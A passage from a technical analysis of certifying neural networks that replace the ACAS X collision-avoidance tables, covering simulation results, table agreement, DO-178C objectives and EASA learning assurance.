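| Origami, moderate merging | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% |
| Origami, most merging | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% |
| Single neural network | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% |

The network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. It also gave fewer alerts and fewer reversals, which are changes in the direction of its advice. Comparing the two systems' risk ratios would give the same 18% reduction, because both are measured against the same risk without any system.

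The table also shows that the share of changed advisories is a poor predictor of safety. Safety depends on which advisories change and in what direction. The most heavily merged version changed more than a tenth of the advisories and had almost the same collision rate as the original. The moderately merged version changed about half as many and had fewer collisions, but many more alerts.

The network's lead is uncertain. If all encounters had equal weight, the network would have had about 41 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (191 against 232). The published figures have no margins of error. Julian and colleagues also point out that their encounters concentrate on near misses, so the reduction in alerts may not hold in more varied traffic. The comparison may also favour the network because the equipment read the table at the nearest grid point, while the network could use the exact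 state. In one simulated encounter, the network ordered a left turn earlier than the table did and avoided a collision, but a table with better interpolation might have done the same.

### Two corrections to the small networks

The 45 small networks did worse at first. By then, the designers had revised the table to reduce split advisories, in which the system declares the aircraft clear of conflict and then has to alert again. Julian and colleagues compared the new table with three versions of the small networks in 10 million encounters:

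| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| With the "clear of conflict" penalty handled separately | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Also trained with online scores | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first version of the network had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. Part of the problem was a penalty that discourages the system from ending an alert too early. It applies to "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight. The penalty starts abruptly at that distance, so scores close to zero are next to scores as low as −15. Because a network is a continuous function, it uses a lot of its limited capacity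 to represent such a sharp drop, which makes its scores less accurate elsewhere too.

The penalty depends only on the aircraft's positions and speeds and on the previous advisory, so the researchers took it out of the training data and had ordinary code add it back to the network's output. This improved the scores throughout the table, but an applicant has to verify the added code as well as the network.

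The asymmetric loss caused the other problem. It penalizes errors less when they raise the best score or lower the others, so it tends to widen the gap between the best score and the rest. In flight, ACAS X adjusts the scores with "online" scores, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. Because the gap was too wide, the same adjustment changed the table's advisory but not the network's. The researchers fixed this by applying the online scores before deciding which advisory the loss should treat as best.

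The final version of the network had 1.4% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. If all encounters are weighted equally, that is about 21 fewer collisions in 10 million encounters, too small a difference to show that the network is safer. Reversals rose by 16%, while alerts and split advisories fell. These results support the conclusion that the network and the table perform similarly overall on this set of encounters, but they do not support the larger safety gain found in the 2016 test.

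Such averages can hide harmful advisories, which Bak and Tran later found in the public networks. Even with perfect sensors and immediate compliance, these advisories cause a near mid-air collision in some encounters where one would not otherwise have happened.

### How closely the public networks match the current tables

Boniol and colleagues chose five of the 45 public networks, one for each previous advisory, and compared their advisories with the Xu tables state by state. They reported separate results for states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" and states where it is a turn.

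| Network | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

These networks appear to give the wrong advisory in 30–43% of the states that require a turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of approximating narrow regions where a small change in the encounter calls for a different advisory.

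However, the networks almost certainly learned from a different version of the tables. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer already described the networks as prototypes from an early version of the Xu table, while Boniol and colleagues cite the Xu standard that EUROCAE published in December 2020. The newer tables also have a much finer grid and ten values of τ, whereas the networks cover nine.

The disagreement therefore includes both the network's errors in reproducing its own table and the changes that designers later made to the table. A network that had copied the early table perfectly would still disagree with the new one wherever the designers had changed the advisory, so the 57–70% figures are not the error rate of neural compression. Separating the two causes requires the original table or newly trained networks.

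Agreement is higher when a network is compared with the table it learned from. The earlier studies tested the large network this way and found 90–94% agreement on turn advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer trained smaller networks for HCAS and for a version of VCAS in which the intruder flies level. These gave the correct advisory in 97.9% and 94.9% of states respectively, but those figures combine turns and climbs with "clear of conflict". The large network changed 6–10% of turn advisories but only about 2% of advisories overall, so networks do seem to reproduce manoeuvre advisories less accurately, though the newer comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

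The public networks do not faithfully reproduce the current tables, so a proof about their behaviour does not apply to a network for today's equipment. An applicant who wanted to use such a proof as evidence would have to train new networks on the exact tables in the standard and record which edition of the standard the tables came from.

### What overall accuracy conceals

"Clear of conflict" covers a large share of the table and is easy to learn, so it dominates overall accuracy. Suppose it is the correct advisory in 95% of states, and a network agrees with the table in 98% of those but only 60% of the rest. The network's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 96%, compared with 95% for a network that always outputs "clear of conflict".

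Separate figures for each advisory solve that problem but still count all mistakes equally. When the table advises a strong left turn, a weak left is usually a less serious error than a right turn. Missing a turn advisory may be harmless if the network issues it a second later, or the error may persist until the aircraft are too close. As with the counterexamples in run 13, the share of grid points with errors doesn't give the share of real encounters affected. An applicant would need to show which advisories the network substitutes for which, where the errors cluster, and what happens when an encounter passes through several states in a row where the network is wrong.

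### Training and testing on the same table

Julian and colleagues trained their networks on every state in the table and then measured the errors on the same states. In ordinary machine learning, this would be a serious mistake. A network that recognises runways, for example, will process images in service that were not in its training data. If it has memorised its training images, testing it on those images will make it look far better than it is, so developers hold back some data for testing.

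A table has a fixed number of known entries, and the aim is to memorise them. Christensen and colleagues, who train their networks in the same way, note that earlier work even encourages overfitting. Holding back a fifth of the states would leave the network untrained on advisories that it has to reproduce. Testing every state also gives an exact count of the errors rather than an estimate from a sample. The argument for training on every state depends on checking the complete table with the same parameters and arithmetic that the aircraft will use.

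The count does not include states between the grid points. A network can match the table at two neighbouring points and give a different advisory halfway between them. Christensen and colleagues' statement that the trained system has been tested on "every possible scenario" is true only of the states in the table, and real aircraft are rarely exactly at one of those.

Their own design rounds each state to the nearest grid point before using the network, so the network receives only inputs that the developers have already checked. Rounding also removes the smooth behaviour between grid points, which Julian and colleagues consider the reason their network sometimes did better than the table. Without rounding, an applicant needs another way to check the network between grid points, such as a mathematical proof that covers a whole range of inputs.

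Simulated encounters also test states between the grid points, and holding some back is still necessary to detect overfitting. Julian and colleagues found excess reversals in simulation, changed the training twice and reported results for all three versions on a set of 10 million encounters. Two changes give little opportunity to tailor a network to particular encounters, but an applicant who made dozens could end up with a network that does well mainly on that set. The final comparison with the table should use encounters that played no part in the design.

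## What DO-178C asks of software and where a trained network falls short

A network that did well in all these comparisons would still be airborne software, so its manufacturer would have to satisfy DO-178C. The standard lists objectives rather than setting a permitted number of bugs or a failure rate for code, and the manufacturer meets each objective with evidence such as requirements, reviews, test results and records that link them. A trained network breaks some of those links. Its program is short and ordinary, but nearly all its behaviour comes from thousands of numbers that no engineer chose individually.

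### The chain from requirement to test

The chain starts with system requirements, which take account of the aircraft's safety assessment. The software team uses these to write high-level requirements, which define what the software must do. Low-level requirements then describe how the software must do it, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code, and run them on the compiled program.

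Trace data connect the steps, so a reviewer can work down from the requirements to confirm that each one was implemented and tested, and up from the code to confirm that a requirement calls for every piece of it. The upward check is one of the main defences against unintended functions. Some low-level requirements, such as a time-out that a designer had to add, have no parent. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the applicant has to pass them to the safety assessment because nobody at system level has considered them.

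The number of objectives depends on the software level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the applicant writes accurate and consistent high-level requirements and tests the program against them. From Level C upwards, those requirements must also be verifiable. The applicant must also write low-level requirements, check their accuracy, trace them to the high-level ones and cover them with tests. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must do many of these checks. ACAS Xa's advisory software is Level B, so a network in that role would have to meet 69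 objectives.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. Statement coverage means that every statement runs at least once, and decision coverage that every decision comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires evidence that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program alerts if an intruder is close and is either converging or at the same height. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

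| Close | Converging | Same height | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the intruder is close, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between the first and third rows, which differ only in whether the intruder is converging, and between the last two, which differ only in the height condition. If a programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", the second test would fail. If no requirements-based test reaches a piece of code, that suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for.

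### Full coverage from one test

Coverage is a useful measure when a program's behaviour lies in its branches. One of the public collision-avoidance networks, with six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters, has hardly any. The program that runs it needs about a dozen lines:

1. Read the five inputs.
2. For each unit in the next layer, multiply the previous layer's values by the stored weights and add the constant.
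3. If the layer is hidden and the result is negative, replace it with zero.
4. Repeat until the output layer, then return its five scores.

Apart from the loops, the only decision is in step 3, and it has two conditions. When the program processes a single ordinary encounter, some of the 300 hidden units will almost certainly be negative and others positive. The scores represent penalties, so at least one of the five outputs will usually be negative too, and the program leaves it unchanged because the output layer is not hidden. That one run executes every statement, takes the decision both ways and produces the three combinations that MC/DC needs, so it satisfies the coverage criteria even for Level A.

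If all 13,305 parameters were replaced with random numbers, the same test would very probably still give full coverage, although the advisories would be meaningless. The test has checked only one of the about 9 million states that each network would have to reproduce at the resolution of the current Xu tables.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input covered all of a network's code. They conclude that an applicant can meet the coverage objectives but that the result is not representative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, also write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. Cofer (2023) added in a presentation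 that such coverage can't reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

Researchers have proposed counting units instead of statements, such as by checking that every unit is active in at least one test. This measure is stricter, but probably only slightly, because a modest set of encounters could switch most units on and off. The network's output depends on which units are active together, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Most of these can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

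Jeannin and colleagues pointed out that code that reads the table has the same weakness. But a reviewer can look up a particular encounter in the table and compare its five scores with the published standard, whereas no weight in the network corresponds to any particular encounter.

### Writing requirements for a copy of a table

A network that copies a table is easier to specify than one that interprets camera images, because its developers can write down exactly what it should do. The requirement "The network shall choose the table's best advisory in every state of the table" is precise, and a computer can check it, but the published networks don't meet it. Even the large network that Julian and colleagues trained in 2016 differed from the table on about 2% of advisories.

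The applicant could relax the requirement to 98% agreement. This would be just as verifiable, and the network might pass, but it would permit any advisory, including a turn towards the intruder, in up to 180,000 of 9 million states. A usable requirement has to define which disagreements are tolerable and in which encounters. Nothing in the collision avoidance standard calls for an advisory that differs from the table's, so these tolerances would amount to derived requirements, and the safety assessment would have to consider them. The applicant also needs a requirement for encounters between grid points, where the table doesn't define an advisory until someone specifies rounding or interpolation.

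DO-178C requires robustness tests with abnormal inputs at every level from A to D. A network given an impossible distance still returns five scores, so conventional code has to check the inputs first. The applicant can write, trace and test requirements for that code in the usual way.

Traceability fails below the high-level requirements. Nobody can name the requirement that a given weight implements, because every weight may affect the scores in millions of states. Cofer calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that someone could trace to a specific requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues are more cautious. They treat traceability as an objective that the network fails to meet, so the applicant must find a substitute for it.

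### Are the weights data or design?

DO-178C has two categories that might fit the weights, and they lead to different obligations. The weights could be treated as a parameter data item, as the table itself probably would be, or as design, which would make them a form of low-level requirement.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, publishes unofficial explanations of the standard. Its *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022) explains the two objectives for parameter data. The first applies at Levels A to D and requires the file to have the structure defined in the high-level requirements, with nothing extra, and each element to have the correct value and be consistent with the others. The second also applies at Levels A to C and requires verification to cover every element. The group compares this second objective to structural coverage for code.

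Engine controls provide a good precedent for treating the weights as data. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) describes a control unit that corrects its pressure sensor with a lookup map. The software is Level A because a sensor error can make the engine flame out. Engineers verify that the code handles any map of the permitted size and range, and the factory then loads a different map into each unit. If a map that can stop an engine counts as data, a table of collision-avoidance scores plausibly does too, and replacing the table with weights would swap one data file for another. When a new edition of the standard changes the table, the manufacturer would retrain the network without changing the program. However, every unit would carry the same weights, so the file would have to be complete before approval. The Forum notes that changing such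 a file requires an impact analysis, new verification and recertification.

Dmitriev and colleagues reject this option, citing a passage in DO-178C that requires the applicant to be able to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. They consider that practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network that people cannot understand. Their objection is convincing for a network that reads camera images, because no one can list every possible picture. It is less convincing for collision avoidance, where a computer can run a small network on all 9 million states in minutes and compare every result with the table. If inputs are rounded to the grid, as in the design by Christensen and colleagues, that comparison covers every input the network will receive.

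The comparison has to use the aircraft's arithmetic because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues warn, moving a network from the training computers to avionics can introduce subtle discrepancies. When the best two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference could change the advisory.

The objective that each element have the correct value poses a more serious difficulty. Swapping two units in a middle layer of the network, along with all their connections, moves about 200 stored numbers but leaves every score the same apart from rounding. Training again from a different random start could produce an equally good network with almost no numbers in common. No high-level requirement can therefore define the correct value of a single weight. An applicant could argue that a file is correct if it is identical, bit for bit, to the one that passed the complete comparison. That seems reasonable, but this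 criterion applies to the whole file, whereas the objective applies to each element. The coverage objective, by contrast, is too easy to meet, because every evaluation reads all 13,305 numbers and so a single test covers the entire file.

Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the network as design. Training would take place at system level, and the software team would receive the trained network as its low-level requirements. The network can serve that purpose because a programmer needs only the layer sizes, the weights and a few arithmetic operations to write the code. The weights also differ from a calibration map, which adapts a finished design to one sensor, because changing them changes the algorithm that decides which way the aircraft turns. Calling them data could let an applicant avoid the scrutiny that an algorithm normally receives.

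| | Weights as a parameter data item | Weights as low-level requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Calibration maps in engine controls | Design models from which engineers generate code |
| Applicant must show | Every value is correct, and verification covers every value | The network complies with the high-level requirements and traces to them, and tests cover it |
| What a complete comparison with the table provides | Evidence that the file as a whole is correct | Evidence of compliance |
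| Remaining gap | No single weight has a defined correct value | No trace from weights to requirements, and no meaningful coverage measure |
| At Level D | The "correct value" objective still applies | The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply |

At Level D, design is clearly the easier category. At Level B, data looks like the better category for a network with a complete reference table, because the remaining gap is the meaning of "correct" and the applicant can offer strong evidence in place of the usual kind. Dmitriev and colleagues' objection still applies to a network without a table.

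### Supplements on tools, models and proofs

Three companion documents to DO-178C are relevant to the problem. One of them, DO-330, covers tool qualification. *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, a guide from the software vendor TASKING, describes qualification as making sure that the risk from tool errors is acceptably low. The risk may be low because errors are unlikely, because another step would detect them, or because they cannot affect safety-critical behaviour.

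The training software produces the network's weights, which are then loaded onto the aircraft. DO-178C applies its strictest qualification criterion to tools of this kind. For parameter data, however, the Forum for Aeronautical Software advises that such a tool needs qualification only if the parameter file is not verified against the two data objectives. If a second tool automates that verification, it needs qualification under a more lenient criterion.

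DO-330 has five qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. For Level B software, an unverified training framework would need TQL-2, while a program that compares the network with the table would need only TQL-5. If the applicant also used the comparison to justify omitting other checks, the program could need TQL-4. The comparison program could be very short, whereas general-purpose training frameworks are huge and change often, so qualifying one to TQL-2 would be very difficult.

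A qualified framework could also still train an inaccurate network. When Julian and colleagues trained a network with plain squared error, it lost more than a quarter of the table's turn advisories because of the choice of loss, not a bug. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the qualification criteria to tools that train networks or manage their data. That could help most where developers have no complete reference to check the result against.

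DO-331 covers development with models, such as control diagrams from which engineers generate code. It is the basis for treating a network as design. It also lets an applicant meet most of the verification objectives for low-level requirements by running a model on test cases, provided the applicant shows that the test cases, procedures and results are correct. With a reference table, the test cases are the table's states. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not solve the traceability and coverage problems.

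DO-333 allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. A proof can cover every input in a range, including the points between grid states, so it addresses what structural coverage misses in a network. The applicant has to justify that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true. Somebody also has to write the properties, and a proof that the network never turns towards an intruder in one region does not cover its advisories in another.

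### The runway-sign study

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes the most detailed public attempt to take a network through DO-178C. They developed a network that finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, and considered three uses for it. Reading signs aloud to the pilot would be Level D, because the pilot can still see them. Warning the crew and then braking automatically would be Level C. Guiding an autonomous aircraft would be Level A or B.

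The researchers carried out the Level D version. They wrote requirements for the network, including that it find more than 95% of signs and process an image within 100 milliseconds. They treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements and had colleagues review them. The final set contained 500 flight simulator images, 30% of them for testing, and the researchers added about 50 frames from real taxiing videos. The network correctly detected more than 99% of the signs in the combined test set.

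They concluded that a Level D network can meet all the applicable objectives. They left three of the eleven development and verification objectives they listed out of the practical study, including compatibility with the aircraft's computer, because they ran the network on a PC and considered those objectives no different for networks than for other software. Their conclusion depends on Level D having no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, which are the ones a network has most trouble meeting.

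About 200 test images are also too few to establish a low error rate. Even with no failures in 200 independent trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The researchers looked at failures on the test images, corrected the data and retrained the network several times, so those images no longer provided an independent check.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, extended the work to Level C by adding a second network with a different structure. Different people developed it in another programming language, using images from another simulator. A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and blocks them if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. The researchers argue that each network then needs to meet only Level D, although the whole system is Level C.

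The researchers analysed 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the compiled program, and used the two-network architecture to justify the other five. But their detailed table uses the architecture to justify only four: derived low-level requirements, traceability, test coverage of low-level requirements, and statement coverage. These four objectives remain unmet, and the researchers argue that the architecture makes this tolerable.

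That reasoning holds only if the two networks make different mistakes. The published measurements cover how closely their boxes overlap, but not how often both are wrong in the same way. Regulators might also reject the lower level for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, so an applicant would have to argue that redundancy is a different case.

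The design would transfer poorly to collision avoidance. The researchers set the monitor's threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, and a pilot who gets no message can still read the sign. A collision avoidance unit that gave no output whenever its networks disagreed would sometimes withhold a needed advisory, which counts as a hazardous failure. Two networks trained on the same table might also fail in the same narrow regions, though developers could count the states where both were wrong.

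The autonomous version of the sign reader, at Level A or B, remained future work. Dmitriev and colleagues listed several ideas for the higher levels, including new coverage measures, large numbers of simulated scenarios, and a monitor that detects unusual activity inside the network, but they had not established how much of each would satisfy a given level. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) returns to Level D.

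The FAA has accepted a similar approach for one real function, also at Level D. Collins Aerospace used a compact network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, an approach similar to neural compression. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA usually uses to settle questions that existing guidance does not cover. The agreement shows that existing procedures can accommodate a network when pilots are free to ignore its advice, but pilots must follow a resolution advisory.

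### The industry's gap analysis

Industry groups had already concluded that the existing standards were not enough. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of a research project with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, observed that those standards require explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace down to the source code. A joint SAE and EUROCAE working group then reviewed the software, hardware and system standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

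The review covers machine learning in general, and some of its concerns do not apply to a network that copies a lookup table, as the comparison below shows. The left-hand column follows the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues.

| Concern | For a network trained on the ACAS X table |
|---|---|
| Data, not written requirements, define the behaviour | The table gives an explicit expected result for every grid state |
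| Training data may be incomplete or wrong | The data are complete on the grid but include nothing between grid points, and they contain any flaws in the table |
| Unintended behaviour is hard to predict and detect | Developers can count every error on the grid, but need other methods between grid points |
| People cannot interpret the system | Each score has a defined meaning, but the individual weights do not |
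| Uncertain outputs must work with conventional systems | The same input always gives the same scores, but score errors can upset the online adjustments and the logic for several intruders |

The remaining concerns are narrower than those for a camera network, but DO-178C provides no accepted way to resolve them at Level B. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence NASA researchers consider necessary for networks that do not change in service, from valid data and measured performance to proof that the compiled version still behaves like the trained one. It leaves open how much of this evidence would be sufficient at each level of criticality. The SAE and EUROCAE group has been turning its list of concerns into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

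## What EASA's learning assurance and the draft industry standard add

EASA addresses the gaps in DO-178C with learning assurance, the planned actions by which an applicant shows that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, so the applicant gives evidence about the data, the training and the finished network. EASA set out the objectives in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The objectives are not binding, but EASA can apply them to a project through a certification review item, which records how the authority and the applicant will deal with a novel question. SAE and EUROCAE are drafting an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, with much the same purpose.

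Issue 02 and the draft standard, as most recently described in public, both apply only up to Level C. ACAS Xa's advisory software is Level B, so a network that issued resolution advisories would be outside the scope of both. Many of their objectives, however, are unusually easy to meet when a complete reference table exists.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V underneath the system-level work, which makes a W. In the first half of the W, engineers train a network on the data and verify it, producing what EASA calls the trained model. In the second half, they turn that network into airborne software, called the inference model, and verify it again.

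The process begins with a plan and requirements for what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, which is the network together with the conventional software and hardware around it. For ACAS Xu, the constituent would include the code that uses τ and the previous advisory to select one of the small networks, scales the inputs, and adds back the "clear of conflict" penalty that Julian and colleagues removed from the training data.

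The applicant then defines the operational design domain, the ranges of inputs and conditions within which the constituent must work. This domain can be narrower than that of the whole aircraft system. For example, a network trained on the public HCAS tables would have a domain with a single speed for both aircraft. Another objective requires the system to monitor whether its inputs are inside the domain, so the applicant would also have to specify what the equipment does when an intruder flies faster than that speed. The range of one variable may depend on another. For instance, the maximum distance could increase with closing speed, because a collision avoidance system must account for intruders farther away when the aircraft are closing quickly.

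EASA does not prescribe a format for any of this. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) adapted a tabular format from an ISO standard for automated driving and applied it to pyCASX, an open-source collision avoidance system that contains HCAS and VCAS. Werner concluded that the method met most of the requirements drawn from the EASA objectives it addressed. The work began at the German Aerospace Center, supervised by Christensen and Stefani, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a later version.

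Werner also reproduces the domain that an EASA research project had defined for ACAS Xu. Its six variables are the time to loss of separation, the intruder's direction and heading, the distance, and the two speeds. The previous advisory is missing, perhaps because the project treated it as selecting which table to use, but an applicant would have to include it somewhere. Werner gives the speeds in feet per minute, whereas HCAS uses feet per second. Confusing the two units would make every speed wrong by a factor of 60, and a reviewer should catch that in the domain definition.

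The applicant must also classify the application by how much authority the human keeps. Issue 02's AI levels run from 1 to 3 and are unrelated to software levels A to E. At Level 1, the system advises and the human decides and acts, as an airline pilot does with a resolution advisory. At Level 2, the system can act automatically while a human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover, the system has full authority, with remote monitoring or none. An uncrewed aircraft that followed Xu's turns automatically would be Level 2 or 3, depending on what its remote pilot could see and stop.

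At the end of this step, the ACAS Xu applicant would hand over the learning assurance plan, the requirements, the domain table, a preliminary architecture and the data quality requirements. Specialists in collision avoidance would have to review the ranges and how they depend on each other.

### Data management when the data are a table

For most applications, collecting and labelling data is a large part of the work, but here the labels are the scores in the table, so no human annotates anything. The applicant would hand over the tables, along with a record of which edition of the standard they came from and every transformation applied to them before training, such as removing the "clear of conflict" penalty.

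EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each. The Xu table passes because its points form a regular grid. But a box between neighbouring grid points has data only at its 64 corners, which combine two values of each of the six continuous variables, and none inside. The check can confirm that no grid state is missing, but it provides no information about the encounters between grid points.

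Representativeness is harder to satisfy because EASA defines it as independent sampling from the input space according to the right distribution, and a grid is not a random sample. Each state in the grid appears once, whether aircraft meet it every day or it may never occur.

EASA wants separate data sets for training, validation during development and the final test. The most awkward requirement is that, for safety-related applications, the test set must share no data point with the other two. Julian and colleagues trained on every state in the table, as did Christensen and colleagues, so no labelled state was left for such a test set. Training on every state makes sense for copying a table, but it departs from the expected means of compliance, and the applicant would have to ask EASA to accept it.

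An applicant may be able to train on every state in the table and still have an independent test set. The optimisation behind the early Xu table produced about 180 times as many points as the engineers kept. The discarded points have scores from the same calculation but were never in the training data. For the table of 120 million states, that would leave about 21 billion test states. The applicant would need access to the raw output, and the test states would be easier than average because the engineers removed points where the scores vary smoothly. They would still test the network between its training points against calculated scores instead of interpolated ones.

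### The network as a surrogate model

Issue 02 has a short section on surrogate models, which approximate the output of a slower and more accurate model. EASA's examples are simulations of structures, propulsion and flight dynamics, but a network trained on ACAS X scores relates to its table in the same way. Two additional objectives apply to surrogates. The applicant records how accurate the reference model is (SU-01) and identifies and mitigates the uncertainty that the substitution adds (SU-02).

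Under SU-01, the applicant would document the table's own flaws, such as the unsafe advisories that Jeannin and colleagues found in a development version of ACAS Xa. The data objectives alone might not expose these advisories, because a network that reproduced them perfectly would have no labelling errors in the ordinary sense.

For SU-02, EASA warns that strong discontinuities make a surrogate difficult to define. The "clear of conflict" penalty, which starts abruptly, is an example. EASA also expects the surrogate's accuracy to match the reference model's credibility, or the applicant to compensate for the difference. When the surrogate completely replaces the reference, as it would on an aircraft without room for the table, nothing on board can correct the surrogate unless the designers add something that does.

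EASA prefers real-world test data, but its surrogate provisions allow test sets made up entirely of output from a high-fidelity model. These test sets must still be separate from the training data.

### Training

Before training, the applicant describes the network's architecture and justifies the loss, starting values and settings. EASA asks how the loss relates to the performance measures. For the asymmetric loss this link is clear, because it penalises the score errors that can change an advisory. The applicant must also confirm that the network cannot continue learning in service, which is simple when the weights are fixed.

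Afterwards, the applicant provides the training curves, the results on the validation data and a description of anything done to shrink the network. Pruning would need particular attention because it changed more of the large network's advisories.

EASA also expects evidence that training is reproducible and, under LM-11, an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. The applicant could train the same network from, say, 20 random starting points and compare the advisories state by state. If the errors always fell in the same narrow regions, the cause would probably be the table's shape or the network's size. If the regions differed between runs, two networks with the same overall accuracy could be dangerous in different encounters, and evidence for one network would not apply to a retrained one.

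As under DO-178C, the training software needs qualification only as far as the applicant relies on it, so fully comparing the network with the table would remove most of the need for qualification.

### Why the generalisation bounds are too loose

LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do in operation than it did on its training data. One family of bounds, which EASA gives as an example, comes from work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

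$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

G is the difference between the two error rates, N is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the size of the largest set of points that this type of model can label in every possible way.

At the resolution of the current Xu tables, one small network would have N = 8,979,984 training states. Nobody knows the exact VC dimension of such a network. Suppose it equals the number of parameters, 13,305, which is a favourable assumption because for deep networks it can be several times larger. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure,

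$$G<\sqrt{\frac{13{,}305\times 7.21+6.9}{8{,}979{,}984}}\approx 0.103$$

A network that gave the wrong advisory in 2% of its training states could therefore be wrong in up to 12.3% of operational ones. If the VC dimension were seven times as large, to account for the seven layers of weights, the gap would grow to 23 percentage points. Reducing the gap to 0.1 points under the favourable assumption would take about 230 billion training examples, about 26,000 times as many as the table provides for one network. Strictly, the formula applies only to models with two possible outputs, and the bound would be looser still for a network with five advisories.

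More grid data would not make the argument valid, because the bound assumes that the training examples are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in service, and a grid is not a random sample. EASA also acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose without an "unreasonable amount of training data".

It points to an alternative that depends on the test set and not on the network's complexity. For n randomly drawn test encounters, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured and the true error rate to

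$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With ten million encounters, the number in the second study by Julian and colleagues, the gap for the same δ is 0.06 percentage points, more than 170 times smaller. Test sets this large are usually hard to collect, but an encounter model can generate one easily. The guarantee then holds for encounters drawn from that model, so its value in real traffic depends on how closely the model resembles that traffic. It also limits only an average over encounters, so a network could meet it comfortably and still turn the aircraft towards the intruder every time one rare geometry came up.

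Rounding every input to the grid removes unseen inputs, but LM-04 still has some relevance. Aircraft visit some grid states far more often than others, so a network with errors in 2% of states could, in principle, be wrong in almost none of its real encounters or in most of them. The applicant would have to weight each error by how often aircraft enter that state, or show that the errors never reach the aircraft.

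### Verifying the trained network

Several objectives appear twice in Issue 02, once for the trained model and once for the inference model. These objectives matter most to this case, and the table lists them in plain words.

| Objectives | What the applicant has to do | Main difficulty for an ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | State how much worse the network may do on unseen inputs, then check that figure with test data | Formulas based on complexity give useless figures, and the grid is not a random sample |
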